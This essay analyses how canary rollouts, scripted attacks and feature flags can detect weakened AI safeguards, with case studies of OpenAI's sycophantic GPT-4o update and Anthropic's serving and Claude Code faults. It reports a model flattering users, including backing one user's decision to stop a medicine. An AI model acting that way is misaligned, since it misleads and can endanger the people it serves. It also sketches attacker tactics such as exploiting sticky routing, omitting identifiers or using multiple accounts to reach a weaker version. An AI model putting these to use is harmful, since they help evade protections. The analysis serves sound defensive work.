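- The tool scores measurements in groups. If a team puts 20 in one group and only the rate of harmful answers fails, the group scores 95, which is exactly the passing score that Spinnaker suggests as a starting point. The team should mark the safety measurement as critical, so that a large enough increase in it fails the whole canary.
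- Operators can tell the tool to treat missing data as zero, which makes sense for error counts if no entry means no error. But if the grader crashes for both groups, the tool then sees two identical rows of zeros and passes the canary.
- An optional setting removes outliers. When almost every minute has a count of zero, a minute with one harmful answer is an outlier, so the tool would probably discard the only evidence of harm.

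Kayenta can still quickly catch a safety filter that has started to time out, if the operator measures timeouts. Catching rare harmful answers requires longer canaries and different settings.

### Looking at the results early

Few operators would wait five days to check the results, and they would be wrong to ignore a disaster on the first day. But the 5% false-alarm rate holds only if they test the data once. If they test every day for five days and stop at the first significant result, the chance of a false alarm rises to about 14%, and more frequent testing raises it further.

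Lindon and colleagues ran 100 simulations in which the two versions were identical, testing after every new pair of observations, up to 5,000 pairs. Two standard tests, including the one that Kayenta uses, raised false alarms in 64 and 57 of the simulations instead of about five. Developers at Netflix had been running Kayenta's tests repeatedly to catch problems early, although the tests are meant to be used once. Frequent false alarms would make engineers less likely to believe a real alarm.

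A *sequential test* solves this by setting a standard of evidence that keeps the chance of a false alarm within the limit, however often anyone looks. It raised no false alarms in the same simulations. To apply the idea to harmful answers, suppose the candidate and the control group get equal traffic. Each new harmful answer is equally likely to come from either group if the versions are equally safe, but has a two-in-three chance of coming from the candidate if the candidate's rate has doubled.

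The operator keeps a running number that starts at 1. Each harmful answer from the candidate multiplies it by 4/3, which is the chance that a harmful answer comes from the candidate if its rate of harmful answers has doubled (2/3), divided by that chance if the rate is unchanged (1/2). Each harmful answer from the control group multiplies it by 2/3. If the versions are equally safe, the chance that the number ever reaches 40 is at most one in 40, or 2.5%, which matches the chance of a false alarm about an increase in the two-sided test used earlier. The operator can therefore check after every harmful answer and stop the rollout when the number reaches 40.

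With the bad change, the candidate typically gives ten harmful answers a day and the control group gives five, which multiplies the number by about 2.3. The test would stop the rollout within four days about half the time. It needs six or seven days to reach the 80% chance of detection that the single test reaches in five, because it allows the results to be checked at any time. If the candidate's rate had increased fivefold, the test would typically stop the rollout within a day.

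More flexible tests of this kind don't require the operator to guess the size of the regression. Lindon and Malek's *Anytime-Valid Inference for Multinomial Count Data* (2020) presents one that compares event counts between groups and allows the overall rate to change during the test. This suits attacks, which may surge at night or after a news story, as long as the changes affect both groups equally.

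At Netflix, Lindon and colleagues used a related method that compares the gaps between events. It took 11 seconds to detect a bug that stopped videos from playing, whereas the company's earlier approach would have taken half an hour or more. It was fast because people start videos constantly. Lindon and colleagues note that measurements with few events take longer, and no statistical method can detect harmful answers that haven't happened yet.

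Two other ideas from their work suit safeguards. The first is to set the largest acceptable difference in advance, and to end the test only when the data show either a regression or a difference smaller than that limit. Otherwise, "no significant difference" may mean only that the canary was too small. The second is to compare the whole distribution of values instead of the average. Netflix worries more about a few very long waits than about a slightly higher average. Similarly, if a grader scores answers for harm from 0 to 10, a candidate could give more answers that score 10 and still lower the average by making many mildly rude answers politer.

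### Scripted attacks on the canary

The canary needs 470,000 conversations because 999 out of 1,000 are harmless and don't test the safeguard. An operator can avoid this by writing the attacks in advance and sending them to both versions. The formula then uses the attack success rates themselves, 5% and 10%, and gives about 430 attacks per version. The medical article *Outcome measurements in orthopedic* calculates that an ankle surgery trial with the same rates would need 433 patients in each group.

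That number is close to the 470 attacks among the canary's 470,000 conversations, but the scripted test takes minutes instead of days and harms no one. Small errors by the grader also matter much less. If it wrongly flags one refusal in 1,000, the baseline's measured rate rises only from 5% to 5.1%. Machines can send thousands of attacks as easily as hundreds, so the operator can also look for smaller changes. Detecting a rise from 5% to 6% takes about 8,200 attacks on each version.

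The attacks should go through the same router, system prompt, filters and tools as users' requests. Otherwise, like replay on a separate system, the test may miss faults outside the model. The operator should leave the test accounts out of the statistics on ordinary users and make sure that the system doesn't block them as abusers partway through the test. To check that the test can detect a weakened safeguard, engineers can send the same attacks to a deliberately weakened version that no user can reach.

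The attacks also have to differ from one another. If an operator rewords each of ten attacks 43 times, it has 430 prompts but learns mainly about ten attacks. The design effect applies here just as it does to many conversations from one user.

The main limitation of a scripted test, as with replaying recorded attacks, is that it covers only attacks the operator already knows.

### Attackers who must find a new method

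The calculations so far assumed a steady stream of attacks whose success rate doubles as soon as the candidate is in use. This fits attackers who repeat familiar tricks. A more dangerous regression may have no effect at first because nobody has found the candidate's weakness yet. A *bypass* here means a method that defeats the candidate's safeguard but not the baseline's.

Suppose that among the people attacking the invented service, 200 are skilled enough to find a bypass, and that each would need 100 days of access to the candidate on average. This isn't an absurd figure. The one serious weakness that testers found in Anthropic's two-stage filter took them the equivalent of about 220 eight-hour days. If discoveries occur at random and at a constant rate, the chance of at least one is

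1 − e^(−*A* × *s* × *T* / *D*),

where *A* is the number of skilled attackers, *s* the share of users who have the candidate, *T* the number of days, and *D* the average number of days an attacker needs. The fraction is simply the expected number of discoveries.

A 1% canary contains two of the 200 attackers on average. In five days they have ten days of access between them, so the expected number of discoveries is 0.1 and the chance of any discovery is about 10%. After a full release to all 200, the expected number in five days is 10, so a discovery is almost certain, and the first typically comes within half a day.

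| Share of users with the candidate | Chance of a discovery in 5 days |
|---|---|
| 1% | 10% |
| 5% | 39% |
| 10% | 63% |
| 50% | 99% |
| 100% | over 99.9% |

A five-day canary at 1% was enough to detect a doubled success rate in the earlier calculation, but nine times out of ten it reveals nothing about a new bypass.

After ten attacker-days without a discovery, the operator can be 95% confident, by the rule of three, only that the discovery rate is below 0.3 per attacker-day. At that rate, one attacker would take a little over three days on average to find a bypass, but 200 attackers could find it in an average of 24 minutes after full release. To have a 95% chance of a discovery at the assumed rate of one per 100 attacker-days, the canary would need 300 attacker-days, which would take 150 days at 1%.

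These figures also describe discovery by attackers, which the operator may not notice. One successful attack won't change the statistics, so the operator will learn of it only if the grader flags it and someone recognises it as new. An attacker who suspects that the candidate will soon be released to everyone also has a reason to stay quiet until then.

The model assumes that the operator assigns accounts at random, that each attacker has one account, and that attackers work independently. Real attackers may do none of these things, and the results change considerably:

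| Situation | Skilled attackers with access | Chance of a discovery in 5 days |
|---|---|---|
| Original assumptions | 2 | 10% |
| Each attacker has ten accounts and can tell which one has the candidate | 19 | 62% |
| Half the attackers volunteer for early access | 100 | 99% |
| The canary includes only customers who never attack | 0 | 0% |
| Every attacker needs at least ten days of study before finding anything | 2 | 0% |

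Extra accounts make a discovery more likely, but they also defeat much of the purpose of a canary, because an operator who intends to expose the candidate to 1% of attackers exposes it to nearly 10%. Assigning people by payment card or device instead of by account makes this harder, though determined attackers can get around it. If attackers can't tell which account has the candidate and divide their time equally among their accounts, the extra accounts don't raise the chance of a discovery, which stays at about 10%. Operators therefore have a reason not to reveal which version a user has, although attackers can often guess from the style of the answers.

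Attackers who share partial results may find a bypass sooner than the model predicts. But if they also post it publicly, the operator may learn of it while only 1% of users have the candidate.

The last row of the table shows why the assumption of a constant rate matters. If attackers need time to learn how the candidate behaves, they are less likely to make a discovery in the first days of a canary than in later ones, and a short canary may have no chance of producing one. The number of attackers can also change, since a well-publicised release draws in people who ignored the baseline.

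An operator can make up the missing attacker-days by hiring testers. Twenty people testing the candidate for 15 days provide 300 attacker-days, as many as a 1% canary gets from the public in five months. If the testers are as skilled as the attackers, they have a 95% chance of finding a bypass that takes one person 100 days on average to find. Unlike attackers, they also report what they find.

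## What the canary measures and what it misses

A canary can include enough users, and even enough attackers, and still miss a weakened safeguard if the operator measures the wrong things. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each published a detailed account of model changes that got past their checks, including small trials on real users. OpenAI's update to GPT-4o caused the model to flatter people, and Anthropic's changes to its serving software made some answers worse. Neither company reported a security failure, so both cases are evidence about safeguards only by analogy.

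### How a weakened safeguard affects each signal

Operators can judge a new version by several kinds of signal:

| Signal | Usual effect of a weakened safeguard | What else changes it |
|---|---|---|
| Service health (errors, crashes, speed) | None, or a slight improvement if a filter has stopped running | Almost every ordinary software fault |
| User approval (ratings, preferences, return visits) | None, or a rise | Tone, length, flattery, fewer needless refusals |
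| Refusal rate | A small fall | Fewer needless refusals, a new style of refusing |
| Filter flags | A rise if the model has weakened, a fall if the filter has | The number of attacks, false alarms |
| Graded harm | A rise | Mistakes by the grader |
| Expert judgement | Sometimes a vague sense that something is wrong | Taste, and which requests the experts try |
| User reports | Usually none at first | Publicity, unrelated faults |

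Service health measures, such as error counts, are the easiest signals to collect and the least useful for detecting weakened safeguards. In *Safe Evaluation and Rollout of AI Models*, a talk on Microsoft's methods, Burns notes that new models and prompts rarely give a clear "working" or "broken" signal, because any change may improve some answers and worsen others. Error counts do reveal a filter that crashes. On 6 June 2025, OpenAI's moderation model for developers returned unusually many errors for 90 minutes, according to the company's *Elevated error rates for omni-moderation-latest between 18:50 UTC and 20:20 UTC* (2025). Error counts miss cases where the filter exceeds a time limit and answers go out unchecked, but an operator can detect these by counting the filter's verdicts. If every answer should have a verdict and 2% of the canary's answers have none, something is broken, whatever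 the users asked.

User approval tends to rise when a model refuses less. *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026) compared people's satisfaction with genuine answers, invented ones and refusals. In every condition that included refusals, people were more satisfied with invented answers than with refusals. Explaining refusals raised satisfaction a lot, but the average was still slightly lower than with no refusals. In *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), direct refusals drew the most negative reactions and partial compliance the least negative. How the model responded accounted for about 22% of the variation in participants' ethical judgements, and the user's intention for 0.04%. Approval therefore probably depends little on whether the model refuses the right people.

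A weakened safeguard lowers the refusal rate, but often by too little to notice. Suppose the invented service's 1% canary handles 100,000 conversations a day, and the baseline would refuse 2,000 of them, made up of 95 of the 100 attacks and 1,905 harmless requests. The bad change lets five more attacks through, which lowers refusals to 1,995, but chance alone typically moves the total by about 45. If the candidate also refuses a fifth fewer harmless requests, the total falls to 1,614. Harmless requests account for 381 of the 386 lost refusals, so the team will reasonably see the drop as an improvement.

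Refusals are also hard to count. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) describes refusals that range from a brief, unexplained denial to an answer that gives reasons, suggests alternatives or criticises the request. A program that searches for stock phrases will miss many of these. The count also depends on how developers train a model to handle risky requests. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) introduced *safe-completions*, in which the model gives the most helpful answer that the safety policy allows instead of choosing between full help and refusal. When such a model replaces one trained to refuse, the refusal rate could fall sharply without any loss of safety.

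The number of answers flagged by an output filter is another signal, but it can move in either direction when safeguards weaken. Flags rise if the model refuses less, because more harmful text reaches the filter, but they fall if the filter itself has weakened, which looks like an improvement. A release that weakens both could leave the count unchanged. Engineers can tell these cases apart by changing one part at a time, or by also running the old filter in log-only mode on the candidate's answers.

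Graded harm is the most direct measure, but a grader finds only what its instructions describe. Its mistakes are hard to measure because human reviewers also make mistakes. Reviewers agreed with OpenAI's grader for factual errors 75% of the time. When the company examined the disagreements, it found that the grader tended to identify more errors correctly than the reviewers did.

Expert testers and ordinary users can notice faults that nobody listed in advance. Experts were the first to warn about the GPT-4o update, and users were the first to report Anthropic's serving faults.

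### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

GPT-4o was the default model in ChatGPT, which 500 million people used each week. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company had released five major updates to the model since May 2024. For each update, engineers test many small training changes separately, then combine them into one candidate.

Part of this training is reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and the training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals cover qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety, and their relative weights shape the model's behaviour. In the April update, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. It also changed how the model used memories of earlier conversations and gave it fresher data.

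Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding *sycophancy* (flattery and excessive agreement) in check. User ratings probably made this worse because people sometimes prefer agreeable answers. Tom's Guide's *Vous trouvez ChatGPT trop lèche-bottes ?* reports on a later Stanford study of 11 models, published in *Science* in March 2026. The models sided with people in personal dilemmas 49% more often than humans did. The study's 2,400 participants preferred the flattering answers and became more convinced that they were right.

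OpenAI's offline tests, which use fixed sets of prompts, looked generally good. Its safety tests could block a launch, but they mostly covered direct harm by malicious users, and none of its pre-release tests measured sycophancy. The company then A/B tested the candidate with a small number of users, and the result was favourable. The A/B test compared thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between pairs of answers, and how much people used the product.

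That test was partly circular because OpenAI had trained the candidate to earn better user ratings and then used user ratings to judge it. If the training had made the model better at pleasing people but worse in some other way, the test would have counted this as a success.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a *New York Times* investigation, that engineers made many versions of the update and chose a handful with the best scores for intelligence and safety. Four employees said that in the A/B test, users preferred the answers of one version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to return to it daily.

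OpenAI also has experts talk to each candidate before launch, which it calls a "vibe check". Some of them reported that HH felt slightly off. OpenAI says its testers didn't explicitly flag sycophancy, and that some were more concerned about tone and style. But Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found HH too eager to validate users and set up an internal chat channel to discuss sycophancy. If the newspaper's account is right, the company had identified sycophancy as a problem before launch but had not measured it.

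OpenAI launched because of positive signals from users, a decision it later called wrong. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, a comment on OpenAI's account, Willison (2025) says the biggest mistake was letting automated tests and A/B results overrule the company's experts. The choice is easier to criticise in hindsight, since expert testers presumably often dislike something about a new version, and a company that stopped each time would release very little. OpenAI could have tested the complaint by having people or a grader compare a few hundred answers from each version for flattery. That would probably have been enough to reveal the fault, since users noticed it almost immediately.

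The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The release notes called the changes to the model's manner subtle. Users soon posted screenshots of absurd praise. When one jokingly asked about opening a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos, pero cometió más errores* (2026) describes a more worrying case: a Reddit user said ChatGPT had supported their decision to stop taking a medicine.

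OpenAI monitored early use and feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday it was clear the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night the company changed the system prompt as a quick way to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours because engineers wanted to keep the service stable. MacRumors' *ChatGPT's Excessive Flattery Prompts OpenAI to Roll Back Update* (2025) reports that by Tuesday the rollback was complete for free users but not yet for paying ones.

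OpenAI monitored the update for two days, but only after everyone had it. If it had held the rollout at 5% over the weekend, about 25 million weekly users would have had the flattering model instead of 500 million. But a pause at 5% might not have revealed the fault, because the A/B test had already exposed a small group and OpenAI saw only that they liked the model. Users may complain publicly only when many of them have the model and can compare what they have seen.

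The baseline was also a poor standard. OpenAI went back to GG, a version from late March. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that GG was sycophantic too, and that OpenAI kept it because it did not want to lose GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding. A canary compares the candidate with the version in use, so several updates that each weaken a safeguard slightly may all pass. To detect this slow decline, operators can also compare candidates with an older version or a fixed limit.

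### Which reforms OpenAI adopted

OpenAI's first explanation, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. Its longer account, three days after the rollback finished, promised the following:

- to treat faults such as invented facts, deception and a bad personality as reasons to block a launch, even if A/B tests look good
- to give more weight to expert testers
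- to improve its offline tests and A/B tests, including tests of whether models follow its published principles
- to let volunteers try some updates first, in an "alpha" phase
- to announce even small updates and explain their known limitations

The evidence is best for the promise about tests. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it published sycophancy scores of 0.145 for GPT-4o and 0.052 for the fast version of GPT-5, where lower is better. In a random sample of answers from early A/B tests, sycophancy was 69% less common than with GPT-4o for free users and 75% less common for paying users. The April test had not included such a count of the unwanted behaviour in real use. OpenAI has also published a safety comparison for at least one ordinary update. In October 2025 it compared the August and October versions of the default GPT-5 model on its tests for disallowed content, which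 included several new sets of prompts.

OpenAI has since blocked a launch over a model's behaviour, withholding GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Shelves New Model Due to Safety Worries* (2026), citing the *Wall Street Journal*, calls this a rare case of a major AI company cancelling a release for safety reasons.

A month later OpenAI released an update that it knew to be worse in some respects. On 29 October 2026 it changed GPT-6 Luna, the model for free users, to make its answers shorter and less flattering. Infobae reports that the new version made more factual errors than the one from three weeks earlier on all six of OpenAI's measures. Its score on a test of mental health conversations fell from 51.73 to 48.68. The standard error of the new score is about 0.97, so the fall is probably not chance. The new version still made fewer factual errors than the model from August.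 OpenAI had listed invented facts among the faults that could block a launch, but evidently a candidate can still launch if it is less accurate than its baseline.

On conversations resembling real use, GPT-5's fast version was significantly worse than GPT-4o at avoiding hateful threats and sexually exploitative content. It also did worse at following an operator's instructions when a user tried to override them. OpenAI's researchers judged the sexual content low in severity, and the company promised improvements. Offline tests had found all of these regressions before the full release, so OpenAI didn't need a canary to discover them.

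Announcements of model changes only sometimes disclose weaknesses. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* now announce even small changes of tone, and two entries from June 2025 list limitations. The entries for the fast-model updates of February, March and May 2026 describe improvements but no known faults. The Luna update came with a technical addendum that disclosed the update's weaknesses.

There is little public evidence of alpha phases for model updates. OpenAI did start a redesign of ChatGPT with a small group of subscribers in November 2026 and asked for their comments. According to TechRadar's *‘Every bit of personality I worked hard to craft is completely gone’*, some complained that the product had lost its personality. Nothing public shows whether expert testers now have more say in decisions.

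Usage still matters to OpenAI. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer GPT-5 was not connecting with users. An accompanying memo set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. Measuring sycophancy lets the people making the decision see both safety and user approval, though the two still conflict.

### Anthropic's three serving faults

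Anthropic's faults arose in the software and settings that run its models, while the weights stayed the same. Anthropic serves Claude on three kinds of chip, through its own service and through the cloud platforms of Amazon and Google. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three faults that overlapped in August and September 2025:

| Fault | Effect | Models | Period |
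|---|---|---|---|
| Requests went to the wrong servers | Lower-quality answers | Sonnet 4 | From 5 August, with a first fix on 4 September |
| A bad setting disturbed the choice of words | Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, obvious errors in code | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 | 25 August to 2 September |
| New code exposed a fault in other software | The likeliest next word sometimes dropped out | Haiku 3.5, probably Opus 3, possibly Sonnet 4 | Late August to 4 September for Haiku 3.5, to 12 September for Opus 3 |

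The last of these shows how a sensible repair can cause harm. A language model calculates a probability for every possible next *token*, a word or part of a word, before it picks one. Some of Anthropic's chips did parts of this calculation at different levels of precision and could produce different results for which token was most likely, so the model sometimes couldn't pick that token. Engineers added a workaround in December 2024, then removed it in August 2025 when they repaired what they thought was the cause.

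The workaround had also been hiding a second fault, in a fast method for finding the most likely tokens. This method sometimes gave completely wrong results, but only with certain model configurations and batch sizes (the number of requests a chip handles together). The same request could succeed once and fail the next time. Batch sizes depend partly on load, so a lightly used canary might never trigger such a fault. Anthropic eventually switched to an exact method that was slightly less efficient.

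The routing fault grew the most. From 5 August, about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests went by mistake to servers that Anthropic was preparing for conversations of up to a million tokens. On 29 August, a routine change to how engineers spread requests across servers unintentionally sent many more short requests there. At the worst hour, on 31 August, the fault affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. Because each person sends many requests, the share of people affected was even larger. About 30% of those who used Claude Code during this period had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server.

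Anthropic's routing was also *sticky*, meaning that the server that handled a request was likely to handle the follow-ups. Some people therefore had a run of bad answers while others had none, and their reports contradicted each other. On Amazon's platform, misrouted traffic never exceeded 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests, and on Google's it was below 0.0004%.

For more than three weeks before the load-balancing change, the routing fault affected about as many requests as a small canary would. But nobody compared those requests with the rest, so the fault didn't provide the information a canary would have. Suppose that 2% of normal answers and 10% of misrouted answers were bad. The rate of bad answers across the whole service would rise from 2% to only 2.06% with 0.8% of requests misrouted, and to about 3.3% with 16% misrouted. Separating the results by server type would show the difference between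 10% and 2%.

Anthropic says its engineers ordinarily run benchmarks and safety tests, make spot checks, and release to small canary groups first. It doesn't say what it measured in those groups or whether each of these changes went through one. Its tests missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. A model that writes a wrong word may correct itself, still reach the right answer, and so pass a test that grades only the final answer.

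Users reported problems in early August, but Anthropic couldn't distinguish these first reports from the usual complaints. It opened an investigation only in late August, when the reports became more frequent and persistent. Engineers knew about the complaints but had no clear way to connect them to particular changes. Privacy rules also limited their access to conversations that users had not submitted as feedback. *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic's public record of the incident, credits users' detailed reports with helping to identify and isolate the bugs.

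Afterwards Anthropic developed tests that better distinguish working versions from broken ones, and added a check for unexpected characters. It also decided to run quality tests continuously on its production systems. A test before release couldn't have revealed the effect of the load-balancing change on 29 August, because the routing fault had already been in production for weeks and engineers had no reason to suspect the new change.

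### How far the two cases apply to safeguards

OpenAI considered sycophancy a safety matter because it can encourage risky behaviour or worsen a mental health crisis. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Those cases span months and several versions, so they don't show how much harm the April update did in the few days it was live. OpenAI was not yet searching conversations for signs of distress, so it couldn't have measured this harm either.

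The lessons about approval and about testing combinations both apply to safeguards against misuse. Training on user ratings can also teach a model to refuse less. And an engineer might remove safety instructions from the system prompt because the model refuses reliably without them, while a colleague reduces the model's refusals because the prompt covers the dangerous cases. Each change could pass its own tests, but together they would leave some dangerous requests that neither the prompt nor the model's training guards against.

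OpenAI already had tests for malicious use that could block a launch, but none for sycophancy. In that respect it was better prepared for a security regression, and it would probably have caught a broad loss of refusals before the A/B test began.

A security regression would be harder to catch in another respect. Everyone who talked to the flattering model could see the flattery, and many complained within hours, which is largely why OpenAI reversed the April update after a weekend. If the same update had made the model willing to explain how to build a weapon, only people who asked would have found out, and few of them, if any, would have complained.

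The same is true of Anthropic's case, in which user reports were the main warning. But routing faults can affect safeguards directly. If one group of servers has an outdated safety filter, or drops the system prompt from long conversations, a routing error would give some users a less protected product even though no one had changed the model, the filter or the prompt. A fault in how the model's words are chosen could also weaken refusals. If the most likely first word of an answer begins a refusal and that word drops out, the model may comply instead. Anthropic did not report that this happened.

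Sticky routing would help an attacker in such a case. If each new conversation had a 0.8% chance of reaching a badly protected server, an attacker would need 125 conversations on average to find one, and could then stay on it. At 16%, the average would be about six. Sticky routing could also mislead a company testing its own service, because a test account that starts on a healthy server may stay there and pass every time.

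Continuous testing is the reform most worth copying. An operator can send scripted attacks through the live service to every group of servers each hour and record the results for each group separately. If the attack success rate jumps in one group after a routing change, engineers can see it without waiting for a complaint.

### Documented successes

No developer appears to have published a case in which a canary stopped a safeguard regression. The closest example is a two-line entry in OpenAI's release notes. On 6 June 2025, OpenAI said it was rolling back a version of o4-mini, a smaller reasoning model, because automated monitoring had detected more "content flags". It had deployed this version less than a week earlier, in an update meant to improve the length of the model's answers.

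This rollback responded to a safety-related signal and didn't depend on a public outcry. But OpenAI doesn't say what share of users had the new version, so it may already have reached everyone. The company also doesn't explain the flags. The model may have produced more harmful text, which would be a safeguard regression. The update may instead have made answers longer, giving the filter more text to flag in each one even if the harmful share stayed the same. Or the filter may have reacted to something harmless. In a thread on OpenAI's forum, *OpenAI is rolling back an o4-mini snapshot* (2025), one user recalled a flag that kept appearing when they asked for a rewrite of something the model had generated. That fits a false alarm, though it is a single recollection. OpenAI's moderation model had its 90 minutes of errors on the same day, but the company has reported no connection.

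The other known cases did not involve a canary. Internal tests stopped GPT-6.1 Astra, and monitored use by staff exposed the problems with OpenAI's long-running agent.

The lack of published successes is only weak evidence that canaries don't catch weakened safeguards, because companies usually explain failures that users have noticed. When a canary works, 99% of users never encounter the fault, so nobody asks for an explanation and the engineers record a routine rollback. Anthropic said it doesn't usually share so much detail about its infrastructure, but made an exception because of the problem's scope and complexity.

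Developers also have reasons to keep such successes private. Describing the weakness might help attackers, especially if a competitor's model shares it, and describing the measurement that revealed it would show them what to avoid triggering. The company would have to admit that it nearly released a less safe product. It also might not know whether it had caught a real problem. A rise in harmful answers from five to ten may be chance, and if engineers roll back at once, they collect no more data to settle the question.

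A developer could publish useful evidence without describing any weakness. It could report how many rollouts it stopped each year because of safety measurements, what share of users had the candidate at the time, and how many stops proved to be false alarms.

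## Feature flags, system prompts and settings

A canary needs a way to pick the 1% of users who get the candidate and keep them on it between visits. Many companies use a feature flag service for this. OpenAI uses one called Statsig, and announced in September 2025 that it was buying the company behind it (*Vijaye Raji to become CTO of Applications with acquisition of Statsig*). Engineers can change a flag in seconds, and the change is often to a setting or a line of text that few people think of as software. Such changes can reach every user with far fewer checks than a new model gets.

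### How a flag assigns a user

The usual method depends on a *hash*, a calculation that turns a piece of text into a number that looks random but is always the same for the same text. LaunchDarkly's *Percentage rollouts* describes a service that combines the user's identifier with the flag's name and a value specific to that flag, called a *salt*. It hashes the result to put the user in one of 100,000 numbered buckets. If engineers set the flag to 1%, users in buckets 1 to 1,000 get the candidate. Raising it to 5% adds buckets 1,001 to 5,000, and users who already had the candidate keep it. Because each flag has its own name and salt, the first users to get one change are usually not the first to get the next.

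Feature flag services usually apply the rollout percentage last. Statsig's *How Evaluation Works* gives the order for an ordinary flag. The service first checks for an override that names the user, then for overrides that cover a group. Next it checks whether the user belongs to a *holdout*, a group that engineers keep on the default values. Then it goes through the targeting rules, such as "paying customers in Canada", each with its own percentage, and applies the first rule that matches. An off switch for the whole flag returns everyone to the old setting.

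When engineers stop a rollout, repair the candidate and start again, the feature-flag service they use affects which users get the repaired version. VanHaren, writing on Statsig's site, explains that Statsig deliberately keeps the same users when a flag goes from 50% to 0% and back to 50%. LaunchDarkly's *Progressive rollouts* warns that its automated rollouts may pick different users after a restart. Keeping the same users limits how many people see a faulty candidate, but it also gives an attacker who found the first weakness an early look at the repair.

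A rollout may not follow its set percentage when requests lack the expected identifier. Statsig hashes an empty identifier like any other, so all such requests land in one bucket, and a 1% canary contains either all of them or none. Cloudflare's flag service can't assign these requests consistently. If it places each one at random, an attacker who sends no identifier can repeat a request until it reaches the weaker version. In LaunchDarkly, if a rollout is set as a percentage of users but a request identifies only a device, the service returns the first version on the list with a percentage above zero. If the candidate is listed first, at 1%, every such request gets the candidate.

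### Separate flags for model, prompt, filter and tools

Suppose the chat assistant has four flags, which its software checks on each request to choose the model, system prompt, safety filter and tools. If attackers learn to misuse the web browser, engineers can switch off browsing for everyone without changing anything else. If the new prompt causes trouble, they can withdraw it and keep the new model.

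However, each on-off flag doubles the number of possible versions of the product. Ten independent flags give 2¹⁰, or 1,024, combinations. If each flag is on for 50% of users, a given combination reaches about 0.1% of them, or about 2,000 of the invented service's 2 million users. Smaller percentages help only partly. With all ten flags at 10%, 35% of users get none of the changes, but only 39% of those who get the new prompt get it without any other change. Testing the new prompt in an otherwise unchanged product therefore doesn't cover the combinations that most of the prompt's users get.

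Most combinations are harmless, since the colour of a button doesn't affect a filter. Safeguards are different because operators build them to cover for each other. Take the two engineers from the previous section, one of whom removes safety instructions from the prompt while the other trains the model to refuse less. Suppose each change is harmless alone, but together they raise the attack success rate from 5% to 40%. Each is at 5% of users, and the invented service receives 10,000 attacks a day:

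| Version | Share of users | Attacks a day | Successful attacks a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither change | 90.25% | 9,025 | 451 |
| New prompt only | 4.75% | 475 | 24 |
| New model only | 4.75% | 475 | 24 |
| Both | 0.25% | 25 | 10 |

The teams responsible for the prompt and the model each see 34 successful attacks a day among their users, when they would expect 25. A difference of nine could easily be chance, so both teams may raise their flags to 100%. The service then has 4,000 successful attacks a day instead of 500.

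Scripted attacks on the final configuration, with both changes on, would reveal this in minutes. Engineers who don't know which changes will interact can test every pair. One configuration tests many pairs at once, so for ten on-off flags, six well-chosen configurations cover every combination of settings for every pair, though not for every group of three.

Flag services can also control which users get which combination of changes. Statsig can keep users in one experiment out of another. This makes each result easier to interpret, but no user has both changes until the experiments end, so it hides the interaction that the operator should worry about. LaunchDarkly can instead give two changes to the same group of users, which amounts to a canary for the combination. A long-running holdout helps detect slow decline, because comparing its users, who have received none of the recent changes,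 with everyone else shows the combined effect of those changes. Whichever method operators choose, they should record the complete set of flag values with every answer so that they can count harmful answers by combination.

### Three faults in Claude Code

In spring 2026, Anthropic made three changes that worsened its coding agent, Claude Code. Developers who used the models directly through Anthropic's API were not affected. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes problems with quality, not security, so they are evidence about safeguards only by analogy, like the company's serving faults in 2025.

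| Change | In use (2026) | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March to 7 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| Code that repeatedly deleted earlier reasoning | 26 March to 10 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| A line in the system prompt limiting length | 16 April to 20 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 |

Anthropic came to regret the first change. Reasoning effort controls how long the model thinks before it acts, and at the high setting it sometimes thought for so long that the program seemed frozen. In Anthropic's tests, medium effort was much faster and only slightly less capable, but users soon complained that Claude Code had become less intelligent. Anthropic added notices and a selector to show people that they could change the setting, but most kept the default, so for most users changing a default has the same effect as changing the product.

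The second was a programming error. When someone returns to a session after more than an hour, the service no longer holds a processed copy of the conversation and has to read it all again. To reduce this work, Anthropic meant to delete the model's old reasoning once, when the session resumed. Instead, the code deleted old reasoning at every later turn too, keeping only the most recent block. Claude had less and less record of why it had done things, so it repeated itself and made odd choices. The deletions also forced the service to reprocess more text each time, and Anthropic believes this is why some users reached their usage limits faster than expected.

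This error got past human and automated code review, several kinds of automated test, and use by staff. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle for an hour, so a test that ran without a break would never have triggered it. Two unrelated changes made it harder to find. One was an internal experiment in how servers queued messages. The other changed how Claude Code displayed its reasoning, which suppressed the error in most command-line sessions. Staff who tried to reproduce the complaints could see nothing wrong, even on the version that customers had. Anthropic took over a week to find and confirm the cause.

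In this case, one change hid a fault in another. This is a flag interaction, just as it is when two changes cause harm together. The hidden fault can also return if someone later switches off the change that was hiding it.

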